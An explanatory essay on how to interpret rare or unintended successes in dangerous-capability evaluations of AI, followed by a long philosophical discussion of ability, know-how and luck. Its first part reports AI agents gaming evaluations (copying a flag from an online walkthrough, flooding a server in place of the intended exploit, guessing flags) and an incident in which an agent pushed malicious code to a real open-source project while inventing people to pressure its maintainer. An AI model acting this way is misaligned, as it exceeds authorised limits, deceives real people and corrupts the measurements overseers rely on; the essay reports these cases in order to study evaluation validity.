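# Lucky and unintended successes in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

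## What a dangerous-capability evaluation asks, and three ways a success can mislead

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding someone through work with a dangerous virus. Companies that build advanced models run these tests on their own products, and governments run them too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does similar work.

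Testers infer a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from what it did on particular occasions. This inference is usually easy, since a model that solves a task nearly every time can solve it. It is harder when a model succeeds only once in a great many attempts, succeeds in a way nobody had in mind, or does some harm that was not part of the task.

### From a task to a decision

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) break such tests into components in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. Evaluators name the capability and choose a task that seems to require it. They specify the system, including the model's version, settings, tools and computation limit. Then they decide what counts as a good answer, how to turn answers into a number, and which statistics to use to separate real differences from random variation. Often they also choose a baseline for comparison.

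Evaluators can seldom test a hazardous capability directly, so they build a safe stand-in. In the cyber tests that AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes, an agent (a model equipped with software that lets it act step by step) must pick apart compiled code or exploit security flaws to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment. In biology the stand-in is often a set of exam questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results on one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts scored 22% and the openly available model gpt-oss-120b scored about 41%, give or take eight points. Evaluators still have to infer the hazardous capability from the result on the stand-in, because a model that beats experts on virology questions has not handled a virus or helped anyone else to.

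The success condition is the rule that decides whether an attempt counts as solved. For a hacking challenge, it can be as simple as a program comparing the string the agent submits with the flag. NIST points out that tasks and scoring rules have to capture what the evaluator meant and resist gaming. A rule can easily fail to capture what the evaluator meant. For example, a tester who wants a model to repair a bug may score it on whether the program passes a list of checks, and a program that passes them will count as a success even if the bug is still there.

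A run is one complete attempt at a task, and the success rate is the share of runs that meet the success condition. If a model solves a task in three of twenty runs, its success rate is 15%. This rate depends on the model's setup as well as the model itself, so it can change when testers improve the prompts, tools or settings. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation.

Developers and regulators then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of capability at which they require stronger safeguards. They usually derive it from a threat model, a description of who might do the harm, by what steps and with what resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for developers' promises to take agreed measures if a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability is one such threshold. *GPT-6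 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, summarizes the level and says a model can reach it by finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems and building working attacks on them without human help. The summary gives no success rate, so someone still has to decide whether a model that does this in one run out of fifty has reached the threshold.

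Published guidance offers little help with that decision. A best-practice document on automated evaluations by NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI testing bodies, leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

### Why the same model gives different answers

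A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, so two runs from the same starting point should match, but in practice they may not. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes this to hardware that runs many calculations at once, and notes that users of OpenAI's GPT-5 cannot set the temperature. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that designers add on purpose from the randomness that comes from the machinery.

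The second kind affects some tokens more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across different chips and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, but those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is least certain, varied significantly.

How much variation between runs matters depends on what is being measured. *Validating Formal Specifications* gave GPT-5 the same job three times, and its success rate stayed close to 96%. Yet for 10 of the 43 requirements in the job, the number of valid test cases changed from run to run, so an average can hold steady while individual results change. A hacking agent is more exposed to this variation because its output at each step becomes part of its input at the next, so one different command early on may completely change the rest of the run. A single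 run is best treated as one sample of what the system might have done.

### Three doubtful successes

A lucky success happens by chance, and the same system would seldom repeat it under the same conditions. Suppose an agent makes no progress on a hacking challenge and submits a guess made up of words from the task description. If the guess happens to match the flag, the scoring program records the task as solved.

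CAISI searched its records of agents working on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, and found that every model had tried to guess a flag on at least one task. Some guessed in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. A model can also get lucky less obviously, when random sampling produces a command that the model would rarely choose and that command happens to lead to a solution.

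An unintended route meets a task's success condition in a way the task's designers did not mean to allow. For example, GPT-5, working on a Cybench challenge, fetched a published walkthrough from the internet, searched it for text in the format of a flag, and submitted the string it found, which was correct.

Another of CAISI's examples is harder to classify. GPT-4o, an older model, had to make a server hang by exploiting a particular known flaw. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, which met the success condition without exploiting the flaw. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman call the first sort of case solution contamination and the second grader gaming. CAISI found solution contamination in at least 0.3% of its Cybench records and grader gaming in at least 4.8% of those from its internal version of CVE-Bench, which includes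 the server test.

Evaluators often call such behaviour cheating, but their definitions differ. Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task actually works, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. AISI says a model cheats when it takes a shortcut that is out of scope or expressly forbidden, though the label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. GPT-4o's flood of data is cheating under Hamin and Edelman's definition whatever the instructions were, but under AISI's only if the instructions ruled it out. An unintended route may also not clearly fit either definition. For example, a model that has seen a challenge and its answer in training may reproduce the answer without taking any forbidden action during the run.

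An unrequested outcome is a harmful result that a model produces without being asked to. For example, an agent whose task was to find a flag in a simulated network proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

This happened at AISI in July 2026, and the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. AISI had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated network, but according to OpenAI, the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the open internet.

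An unrequested outcome is more awkward as evidence than an ordinary test result because nobody planned to measure it. The evaluation had no success condition for planting code in a public project and no planned series of attempts, so investigators had to work out from the records what the agent had done and how close it came. These kinds of misleading success can also overlap. By AISI's account, the agent was trying to solve the challenge, so the malicious code was also an attempt at an unintended route.

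### Whether it can, whether it tends to, and what harm could follow

People who argue about a doubtful success are sometimes answering different questions. One is about capability, and another is about propensity, which is how readily a system does something when it is free to do otherwise. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), testers must find out what a system can do and must also assess its propensities to judge how likely harm is.

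The two behave differently enough to need different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show. For capability they start from a standard model in the theory of testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between them. The chance of success always rises with capability, and it is one half when capability equals difficulty.

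A propensity can be too weak or too strong. The researchers' example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average and the last only $5, so a reckless system chooses badly and so does a timid one. Their model therefore gives each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and success is likeliest for a propensity between them:

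P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

In this formula, θ is the propensity and A scales the peak to 1. Across six model families, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

Under the capability formula, the probability of success never reaches zero. With *a* set to 1, a system three units short of a task's difficulty still succeeds in about 5% of runs. A rare success is therefore what we should expect from a system with a low level of capability. No point on the curve marks where chance ends and capability begins, so anyone who wants to draw that line needs a criterion from outside the formula.

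The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, but combining them too early can hide important differences between models. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, reports how often a model declines harmful requests separately from how severe its answers are when it complies. For example, a model that complies with 2% of harmful requests, at a severity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, would have the same frequency multiplied by severity, 0.018, as a model that complies with 90% at a severity of 0.02. The combined score would not show that the first model rarely complies but gives far more harmful answers when it does.

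Harm also depends on things outside the model. A user who could have done the same damage with a search engine has gained little from the model, so some studies measure uplift, or how much better people do with the model's help than without it. In the AISI incident, the agent wrote malicious code and showed that it was ready to use it, but a person who read the code kept the project from being compromised.

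### Two errors and three claims

People can misinterpret a doubtful success in two ways. The first is to count a fluke as a capability. A developer may then delay a release, restrict access for people with good uses for the model, and assign safety staff to a hazard that doesn't exist. After several false alarms, fewer people will believe the next warning.

The second error is to dismiss a real capability as a fluke. The developer then releases the model without the safeguards it needed, and someone more patient than the testers finds the capability they discounted. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a problem discovered only after its release. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

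At least one developer's written policy gives more weight to avoiding the second error. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that requires deeper testing when preliminary tests "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, with elicitation meant to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The assessors gave it only half marks on this point because the developer had not shown that its elicitation would match the efforts of the people who might misuse the model.

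The second error is also easy to make without noticing. If a model's true success rate is 2%, ten runs will all fail about 82% of the time. A model can also fail at a task it is capable of doing. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that evaluators cannot tell from a score whether a model lacks a capability or misread the request, and that safety training often suppresses a capability without removing it.

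They also separate three claims a tester might make about a capability: that it is completely absent from a model, partially present, or robustly present. A tester can make such a claim exact by stating which inputs it covers. Anwar and colleagues write f|_A ≈ g to mean that the model f does what the capability g requires on the set of inputs A. A model that adds whole numbers reliably but fails on decimals has a real but partial capability for addition. A capability is robustly present only if the model succeeds across the whole range of relevant inputs, including ones the testers did not think to try.

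Absence is the hardest of the three to establish, because the claim covers every prompt and every tool, and nobody can test them all. Clever prompting and further training can reveal a hidden capability, but as Anwar and colleagues observe, failing to find one this way does not prove that it is missing. *The Singapore Consensus* goes further and states that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful capability. Elicitation can also produce a misleading success. A model that can add may multiply if the prompt explains the method in enough detail, and it is then unclear whether the testers revealed a capability or supplied one.

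Whether a success shows a dangerous capability depends as much on how "capability" is defined as on the evidence. Besides the definition in terms of inputs, Anwar and colleagues consider one on which a model has a capability if some part of its internal network can carry out the computation, even if that part is never active. A model could then have a dangerous capability and never display it. Under the definition in terms of inputs, a model that finds the right answer in one run out of a thousand might still count as lacking the capability, depending on how reliable "does what the capability requires" has to be. Researchers have no agreed definition that would settle such cases.

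## A novice surfer rides one wave: whether succeeding once shows ability

Philosophers were arguing about successes that may not show ability long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, though their examples concern people. Suppose a novice surfer rides one wave, and we don't know how many he missed before it or whether he will ever ride another. Did he have the ability to ride that wave?

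Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, uses surfing to illustrate two conflicting intuitions. Once somebody has ridden a wave, we have to concede that he was able to. But before he rides it, "I can surf that wave" is a strong claim. It means that riding the wave is within the speaker's control, and a fluke wouldn't show that.

Boylan gives the name Success to the principle behind the first intuition, which is that a person who does something can do it. In symbols:

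S φ's ⊨ S can φ

Here S is a person, φ is an action, and ⊨ means that whenever the left side is true, so is the right. A rival principle, the control requirement, holds that a person can do something only if doing it is under her control in some substantial sense. The two principles can't both be right, because a surfer who rides a wave by fluke rides it without control. He is therefore able to ride it according to Success but not according to the control requirement.

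The British philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the best-known cases for the control requirement in 1976, and *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2024) quotes two of them. In the first, a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny says the player still lacks the ability to hit it. In the second, Kenny himself can never remember whether "seize" breaks the rule about "i" before "e", so he guesses and is right half the time. He argues that when he guesses right, he spells the word correctly without having the ability to do so.

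### Riding that wave and being able to surf

Kenny's two cases are less alike than they look, because "able" can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains the difference with a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a racquet and a ball, because nothing prevents her from serving. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she loses that specific ability but keeps the general ability, because she has learned to serve and has done it many times.

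A person can also have a specific ability without the general one, at least if flukes count. In Mandelkern's example, a child might be able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm today without being generally able to hit bullseyes. General ability requires more than one success. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré on a typist who claims she can type sixty words a minute. She means that she normally succeeds when she tries, not just that she once reached sixty by a fluke.

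Mandelkern points out that nobody defends Success for general abilities, so riding one wave doesn't show that the novice can surf. The dispute is about whether he was able to ride that particular wave. Mandelkern thinks Kenny confused the two questions, since the darts player who cannot repeat his bullseye lacks a general ability, while the argument about "seize" concerns each separate occasion.

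In AI testing, a capability is closer to a general ability than to a specific one. The dispute about specific ability still matters, because some philosophers explain general ability in terms of it. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that having a general ability is just having the specific ability in a certain range of circumstances. If that is right, a mistaken view of ability on a single occasion will carry over to general ability.

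### "She would if she tried"

The traditional account of ability goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore. Philosophers call it the conditional analysis:

S has the ability to φ if and only if S would φ if S tried to φ.

The appeal of the conditional analysis is clearest in comparison with a simpler theory, on which a person is able to do something if doing it is compatible with her make-up and circumstances. Mandelkern imagines Susie, an ordinary five-year-old, who says she is able to hit the bullseye on this throw. A hit is unlikely but possible, so on the simpler theory her claim is clearly true, though hardly anyone would agree that it is. On the conditional analysis, she is claiming that she will hit the bullseye if she tries, which nobody would call certain.

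But the conditional analysis has known counterexamples. Keith Lehrer described a man who is offered a bowl of red sweets and has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take a sweet if he chose to, so the conditional is true of him. Yet he is unable to take one, because he cannot bring himself to choose to.

J. L. Austin's golfer example poses the opposite problem for the analysis. A good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses. He presumably had the ability to make it, but it is false that he would have made it if he had tried, because he did try. A defender of the analysis can reply that it concerns specific ability, which the golfer lacked on that occasion, and that he kept his general ability to sink such putts. This reply works only if the two kinds of ability are distinct, and it doesn't address the red sweets example.

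Mandelkern adds a case in which Susie is on the ground floor and doesn't know that the lift's wires for the second and third floors are crossed. If she tries to go to the second floor, she will arrive at the third. She can still get to the second floor by pressing the button for the third.

In 2017 Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan proposed a revised definition, on which a person is able to φ if some action is available to her such that, if she tries to do it, she φ's. Pressing the wrong button is such an action, so on this definition Susie is able to reach the second floor. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the three never explain what makes an action available, and without that we cannot say why taking a sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer's man.

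Boylan and Mandelkern both build on the repaired version, and they reach opposite conclusions about Success.

### Boylan's case against Success

Boylan begins with a counterexample to Success, in which a fairly bad darts player never misses the board but regularly hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and the top when he aims for the bottom. As he is about to throw, he knows he will hit one half or the other. If Success were valid, he would be able to hit whichever half he is going to hit, so it would already be true that either he can hit the top or he can hit the bottom. Boylan thinks that this either-or claim isn't true, and that neither of its parts is.

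The result gets stranger with smaller targets. If the board is divided into a million numbered regions, the player will hit at least one of them, so by Success there is a particular region that he can hit on this throw. Boylan says that claim would be "an incredible boast" coming from the player.

According to Boylan, Success seems plausible because of two related inferences, both of which he accepts. The first is from past success to past ability: "I hit the bullseye on that throw, so I was able to hit it." The second is from "can't" to "won't". It sounds incoherent to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will."

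In ordinary logic, anyone who accepts the inference from "can't" to "won't" must also accept Success, the inference from "will" to "can". Boylan avoids this by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false, an idea he borrows from Aristotle's problem about a sea battle. Suppose a ruler will toss a coin this evening to decide whether to fight tomorrow. "There will be a battle tomorrow" is then indeterminate today, because the future is still open. But if the battle takes place, people will look back and call the prediction correct.

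Boylan's account makes "can" behave in the same way. Let I be the set of all the ways the world could still go, given its history so far. Let A be the set of actions open to S, and let α be any one of them. I ∩ α then contains the ways things could go if S does α. Slightly simplified, his analysis is:

- "S can φ" is true if, for some α in A, I ∩ α ⊆ φ.
- "S can φ" is false if, for every α in A, I ∩ α ⊆ not-φ.
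- Otherwise "S can φ" is indeterminate.

A person can do something if at least one of her options would guarantee that she does it, and she can't if every option would guarantee that she doesn't. If neither condition holds, there is not yet a fact about whether she can do it.

Suppose that as a wave approaches, the surfer can either go for it or let it pass. If he lets it pass, he certainly won't ride it, but if he goes for it, he may ride it or fall, so "he can ride it" is indeterminate. It is indeterminate at that moment even if he is about to ride the wave, so Success fails. Once he has gone for the wave and ridden it, there is no longer an open possibility in which he went for it and fell, so "he was able to ride it" is true. The inference from "can't" to "won't" still holds, because "he can't" is true only if every option rules out his riding the wave, and he has to take one of those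 options.

The drawback is that the answer depends on when we ask. Boylan accepts this as the same shift we make with predictions, but Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, suspects that the past tense distorts the evidence. Schultheis and Boylan give a French example of the problem in *Actuality Entailments*. "Luc a pu soulever la valise" means that Luc was able to lift the suitcase, and a speaker cannot go on to say that he didn't lift it. English "was able to" often works the same way, with a meaning close to "managed to". So when we concede that the surfer was able to ride his wave, we may be conceding little more than that he rode it.

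### Mandelkern's argument from probability

Mandelkern defends a slightly weaker form of Success: if a person tries to do something and succeeds, they were able to do it. His evidence is people's judgments of how probable claims about ability are.

Suppose Susie hits the bullseye about once in every thousand throws, purely by luck, and she will throw a dart at 3 pm. Mandelkern thinks the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye then is obviously 0.1%. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, because we are certain that she has no real control over where the dart lands.

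Mandelkern changes the example to address the possible objection that people who answer 0.1% have confused "can" with "will". Susie now has only a 50% chance of throwing at all, so the chance that she will hit a bullseye is 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.05%. The chance that she can hit one still seems to be 0.1%. He gets the same pattern with Ginger, a basketball player who makes 10% of her free throws and has a 20% chance of coming on to take one. The chance that she will score is 2%, but a coach who asks how likely it is that Ginger can score would expect to hear 10%.

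These figures also give him an argument for Success itself. By a law of probability, if one claim entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first. In these examples the chance that a person is able to do something is never lower than the chance that she tries and succeeds. Success would explain why. Mandelkern suggests that, as a default, the two kinds of probability fit together like this:

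Pr(S is able to φ) = Pr(S φ's | S tries to φ)

The right-hand side is the probability that S succeeds, given that she tries. This can only be a default, because in the lift example Susie has zero chance of reaching the second floor if she tries to go there, although she can certainly get there.

Mandelkern treats another of Kenny's cases the same way. Alice is about to draw a card from a shuffled deck without looking. Kenny holds that she can't draw a red card and can't draw a black one, since she has no control over the colour. Mandelkern answers that each claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that the only reason not to assert either is that we don't know which is true. This explanation is less convincing for Boylan's million regions. On Mandelkern's view, it should be practically certain that there is some point the bad player can hit, so low probability cannot explain why saying so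 sounds like a boast.

The evidence is also fairly thin. Mandelkern relies on his own intuitions, informal polling, and a few speakers of Hindi and French. He concedes that people make systematic mistakes about probability, but notes that they usually give them up once someone explains the error, and he sees no sign of people doing so here. A critic could still object that people who answer 0.1% are really estimating how likely Susie is to succeed if she tries. The lift example counts somewhat against this objection, because in that case people's judgements about ability differ from that estimate.

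Santorio's examples suggest that succeeding once doesn't show ability. "Ava can hit the bull's eye on this throw, sometimes beginners are lucky" sounds fine to him, but it sounds wrong with "is able to" in place of "can". He proposes that a claim of ability takes for granted a causal link between the person and the result. An expert's intention to hit the target is enough to cause a hit, provided that nobody pushes her and the wind stays calm, whereas a beginner also needs luck.

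Mandelkern replies to accounts of this kind that questions usually sound defective when they take something false for granted. For example, if Liam has never missed a rent payment, it is odd to ask how likely he is to miss another one. But asking how likely Susie is to be able to hit the bullseye doesn't sound odd in that way.

### Success in enough situations

Jaster's account covers general ability as well as single occasions. On her view, a person has the ability to φ if she φ's in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to φ. Austin's golfer keeps his ability after missing one putt because he sinks such putts in most of the relevant situations. Kenny's darts player misses the bullseye in nearly all of the relevant situations, so hitting it once doesn't give him the ability.

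So ability comes in degrees. Jaster compares a meteorologist who predicts the weather correctly nine times in ten with a colleague who is right only half the time. Both have some ability to forecast, but the first has more. She argues that specific abilities also come in degrees, as with two equally good pianists, one of whom is shaky this morning from too much coffee.

A few attempts don't directly show the proportion of possible situations in which a surfer would succeed, but even one success is evidence about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one novice in a hundred is a natural who rides 90% of the waves he tries, and the other ninety-nine ride 1%. If a novice picked at random rides the one wave he tries, the chance that he is a natural rises from 1% to about 48%, so one ride can be strong evidence of ability without proving it.

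Jaster's definition also lets the context determine what proportion is sufficient and which situations are relevant. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court succeeds in nearly all situations of that kind and in few others. Whether she has the ability to serve depends on which situations we count as relevant.

### One ride in a hundred tries

Suppose the surfer tries to ride a hundred waves and succeeds once, and that his true success rate is 1%. Kenny would deny that he was able to ride even that wave. On Santorio's account, it also isn't true that he was able to, because his intention to ride it wasn't enough to make him succeed.

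For Boylan, it was indeterminate before each wave whether the surfer could ride it, so there was not yet a truth to be uncertain about. Looking back, the surfer was able to ride the wave that he rode, and if his only options were to go for a wave or let it pass, he was unable to ride the other ninety-nine. Mandelkern would agree with both of these later judgments, but before each wave would give the claim "he can ride this one" a 1% chance of being true.

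Alfred Mele's distinction between two senses of ability, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, would make both sides partly right. A person who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but not the intentional ability, which requires control. The surfer, too, would have had the simple ability to ride his wave but not the intentional one. Mandelkern doubts that "able" has this second sense. If it did, he argues, we could sensibly say that there is no chance Susie will be able to hit the bullseye but that she might hit it anyway.

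On Jaster's view, the surfer has at most a very low degree of ability, and a 1% success rate is too low by the usual standards for surfing. The same rate could be more than enough for something harder. A golfer who holed one tee shot in a hundred would be exceptionally good at it.

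## A skater lands a jump by mistake: luck, know-how and intentional action

The surfer's ability was in doubt because he so rarely succeeded. Bengson, Moffett and Wright (2009) imagined a skater who lands her jump every time but still doesn't seem to know how to do it.

Irina, a novice figure skater, decides to try a salchow. In this jump the skater takes off from the back inside edge of one skate, turns at least once in the air, and lands on the back outside edge of the other. Irina mistakenly thinks she should take off from the front outside edge and land on the front inside edge. But she also has a neurological abnormality that makes her body move differently from how she thinks it is moving. Whenever she tries to do the jump she has in mind, her body performs a correct salchow, and she never notices the difference.

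Bengson, Moffett and Wright also asked members of the public about Irina. *One More Twist ~ Knowledge How and Ability* (2019) reports that the vast majority judged that she is able to do a salchow but doesn't know how to do one. If that majority is right, someone can succeed reliably at a task without knowing how to do it. A tester who has watched a system solve a task in all of a hundred runs has excellent evidence that it is reliable, but could still ask whether it knows how to do the task.

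### A disposition or a piece of knowledge

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something isn't a matter of knowing facts about it. On the usual reading, he took know-how to be a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes his best-known argument. If a person could do something intelligently only after considering facts about how to do it, she would also have to consider those facts intelligently. That would require her to first consider more facts, about how to consider facts, and she would never get started.

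Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposing view, intellectualism, in 2001. They hold that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts:

A person knows how to do something if and only if there is some way of doing it that they know is a way for them to do it, and they think of that way under a practical mode of presentation.

The last clause deals with a difficulty that *Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker 2024) explains using Stanley and Williamson's own example. Hannah can't ride a bicycle. She watches John ride one, and he tells her truthfully that this is a way for her to do it. She now knows that fact but still doesn't know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson answer that people can think of the same fact in different ways. A man who sees himself in a mirror but takes it for a window may believe that "that man" has burning trousers without believing that his own are on fire.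 On their view, Hannah lacks the practical way of thinking about cycling. They concede that anyone who thinks in this way must have certain complex dispositions, which brings them closer to Ryle than their definition suggests.

Irina seems to be a problem for Ryle, because she is disposed to do a salchow whenever she tries to, and if know-how is just such a disposition, she has it. Intellectualists can deny that she knows how, because the way of jumping she has in mind isn't a way to do a salchow. Someone might object that, given Irina's abnormality, trying to do the wrong jump is a way for her to do a salchow, and she does believe it will work. But her belief is true only because of an abnormality she doesn't know about, and most philosophers hold that a belief that is true only by accident isn't knowledge.

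Carter and Czarnecki, in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, defend the Rylean claim that being reliably able to do something is enough for knowing how to do it. The word "reliably" excludes a man who opens one lock in every thousand he tries to pick. They agree that Irina doesn't know how to do a salchow, but deny that she has the ability.

Carter and Czarnecki model Irina's case on two older examples about knowledge. Alvin Plantinga described a man whose brain lesion causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. Keith Lehrer described Mr TrueTemp, who unknowingly has a temperature sensor in his head and always has the right belief about the temperature. Both men are reliably right, but many philosophers deny that they are right through any ability of their own, because the lesion and the sensor are not properly connected to the rest of their thinking. Carter and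 Czarnecki treat Irina's abnormality in the same way.

One objection to this reply is that most of the people surveyed thought Irina was able to do the jump. Jaster's account of ability seems to support them, since Irina succeeds in nearly every situation in which she intends to. Carter and Czarnecki answer that "able" has looser senses. We can say that a glass is able to withstand a child's grip without implying that it knows how. That is fair, but they now need to distinguish a person's own ability from a mere disposition. They require that the person's understanding of what she is doing fit with what she does, which already looks a lot like know-how.

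A person may also know how to do something without being able to do it. Bengson, Moffett and Wright gave 190 people a story about Pat, who has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years but has never been able to do them himself. Some of his students have competed in the Olympics. Of the people asked, 81% judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them.

Barker thinks these answers depend on an ambiguity. Pat knows how one does the stunts, but he doesn't know a way for him to do them. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, accepts both readings as ordinary English. "She knows how to ski" sounds true when an instructor is explaining the technique perfectly to her students, but ridiculous when we watch her fall on her face.

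### Surprises and flukes

Know-how also helps explain the difference between doing something intentionally and just having it happen. In *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) borrow an example from Ryle in which a clown tumbles on purpose and a clumsy person tumbles by accident. Part of the difference seems to be that only the clown knows how to tumble.

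A person can want a result, aim at it and get it without bringing it about intentionally. The standard example is a novice who hits the bullseye with his first dart. Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* compares two shooters in a rifle contest. Jake, an expert, aims at the target and hits it. Mike, a novice, wants to win just as much. His hands slip and his shot goes wild, but by extraordinary luck the bullet still hits the target. Most people are reluctant to say that Mike hit it intentionally.

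Donald Davidson's carbon-copy example is harder to classify. A man presses heavily on a page as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know, or even believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if the man does produce ten legible copies, he has certainly made them intentionally.

Michael Thompson and Will Small disagree with this view about at least one version of the story. They accept that the man makes the copies intentionally if he can check the bottom sheet and write again until he has ten. If he has only one try, Thompson compares him to a lottery winner, who also gets no second chance and doesn't know that what he is doing will be enough.

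Kirley (2022) replies in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* that this comparison confuses two kinds of luck. A success is surprising if the person didn't expect it, and a fluke, roughly, if it was not fully in their power to bring it about. In one of his examples, a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up. She has a five in six chance, so winning won't surprise her, but it is still sheer luck. A dancer with stage fright may be sure she will get a difficult move wrong. If she gets it right, she is surprised, but she has done it intentionally because she was using a skill she had practised.

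Kirley groups the man making copies with the dancer. Making ten copies at once is evidence that the man could do it again in similar circumstances, whereas winning a lottery is no evidence that the winner could win again. But Davidson doesn't say how often the man would succeed. If pressing that hard on that stack produced ten copies only one time in fifty, Kirley's verdict would be much less obvious.

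Some experimental evidence favours Kirley's distinction. In a 2007 study, Mele and Cushman told people about Earl, an excellent bowler who believes the pins in front of him are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. The pins are ordinary, and he knocks them down easily. Most people said he did so intentionally.

A high chance of success does not always make an action intentional, though. Pavese and Henne described a game show contestant who wants to open door three and presses a button that is supposed to open one of ten doors at random. She doesn't know that someone has fixed the button to always open door three. She is certain to succeed, but people denied that she opened door three intentionally.

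People also judge luck differently when a lot is at stake. Quillien describes a case that Nadelhoffer tested in 2005, in which a man prevents a nuclear reactor from exploding by guessing a computer's ten-digit password. If every combination of digits was equally likely, his chance was one in ten billion. Participants still judged that he prevented the explosion intentionally, though they might have answered differently if asked whether he entered the right password intentionally.

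A bad outcome can also make a lucky success seem intentional. In Knobe's version of the lucky rifle shot, a novice shoots at his aunt and kills her, and people said he killed her intentionally, although Quillien notes that later work complicates this result. People reviewing a system's only success at a harmful task may have the same bias and see purpose and skill that they wouldn't see in an equally lucky success at a harmless one.

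### Five experiments on lucky beliefs

In the rifle contest, luck affects the shot on its way to the target. Pavese and colleagues ran five experiments, with participants from the United States, to test what happens when the luck lies in the person's beliefs instead. Each participant read an ordinary or a lucky version of one story, then rated three statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). The statements were that the character knew the relevant fact, knew how to do the action, and did it intentionally.

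The first experiment used three stories of the same kind. In one, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever has won a promotion. A trustworthy friend tells him that it was Ed, so he writes to what he remembers as Ed's email address. But Susan won the promotion, and the address is hers, so the message reaches the right person. In the ordinary version, Alvin believes that Susan won and that the address is hers.

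In the second experiment, Alvin hates cruises and wants to lose a lottery whose prize is a cruise. He picks one number out of a million and loses. In the ordinary version, he knows his boss has fixed the draw, and he avoids the winning number.

The third experiment was about a desert guide who leads her group north towards what looks like water. In the lucky version, she has seen a mirage, but a pool happens to lie in the same direction.

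The last two experiments were about a spy who has to send a radio signal at exactly 4 pm. In the lucky version, her clock has stopped but shows the right time because it stopped exactly 24 hours before she looks at it. The average ratings were as follows.

| Story | Participants | Knows how: ordinary version | Knows how: lucky version | Did it intentionally: ordinary version | Did it intentionally: lucky version |
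|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion email and two similar stories | 478 | 40.0 | 3.8 | 43.1 | −9.8 |
| Losing a lottery | 157 | 39.0 | −6.7 | 43.7 | 2.1 |
| Water in the desert | 159 | 18.1 | −19.4 | 28.3 | −10.8 |
| Stopped clock | 157 | 44.4 | 40.3 | 44.2 | 13.9 |
| Stopped clock, reworded | 158 | 46.5 | 31.3 | 46.4 | 11.5 |

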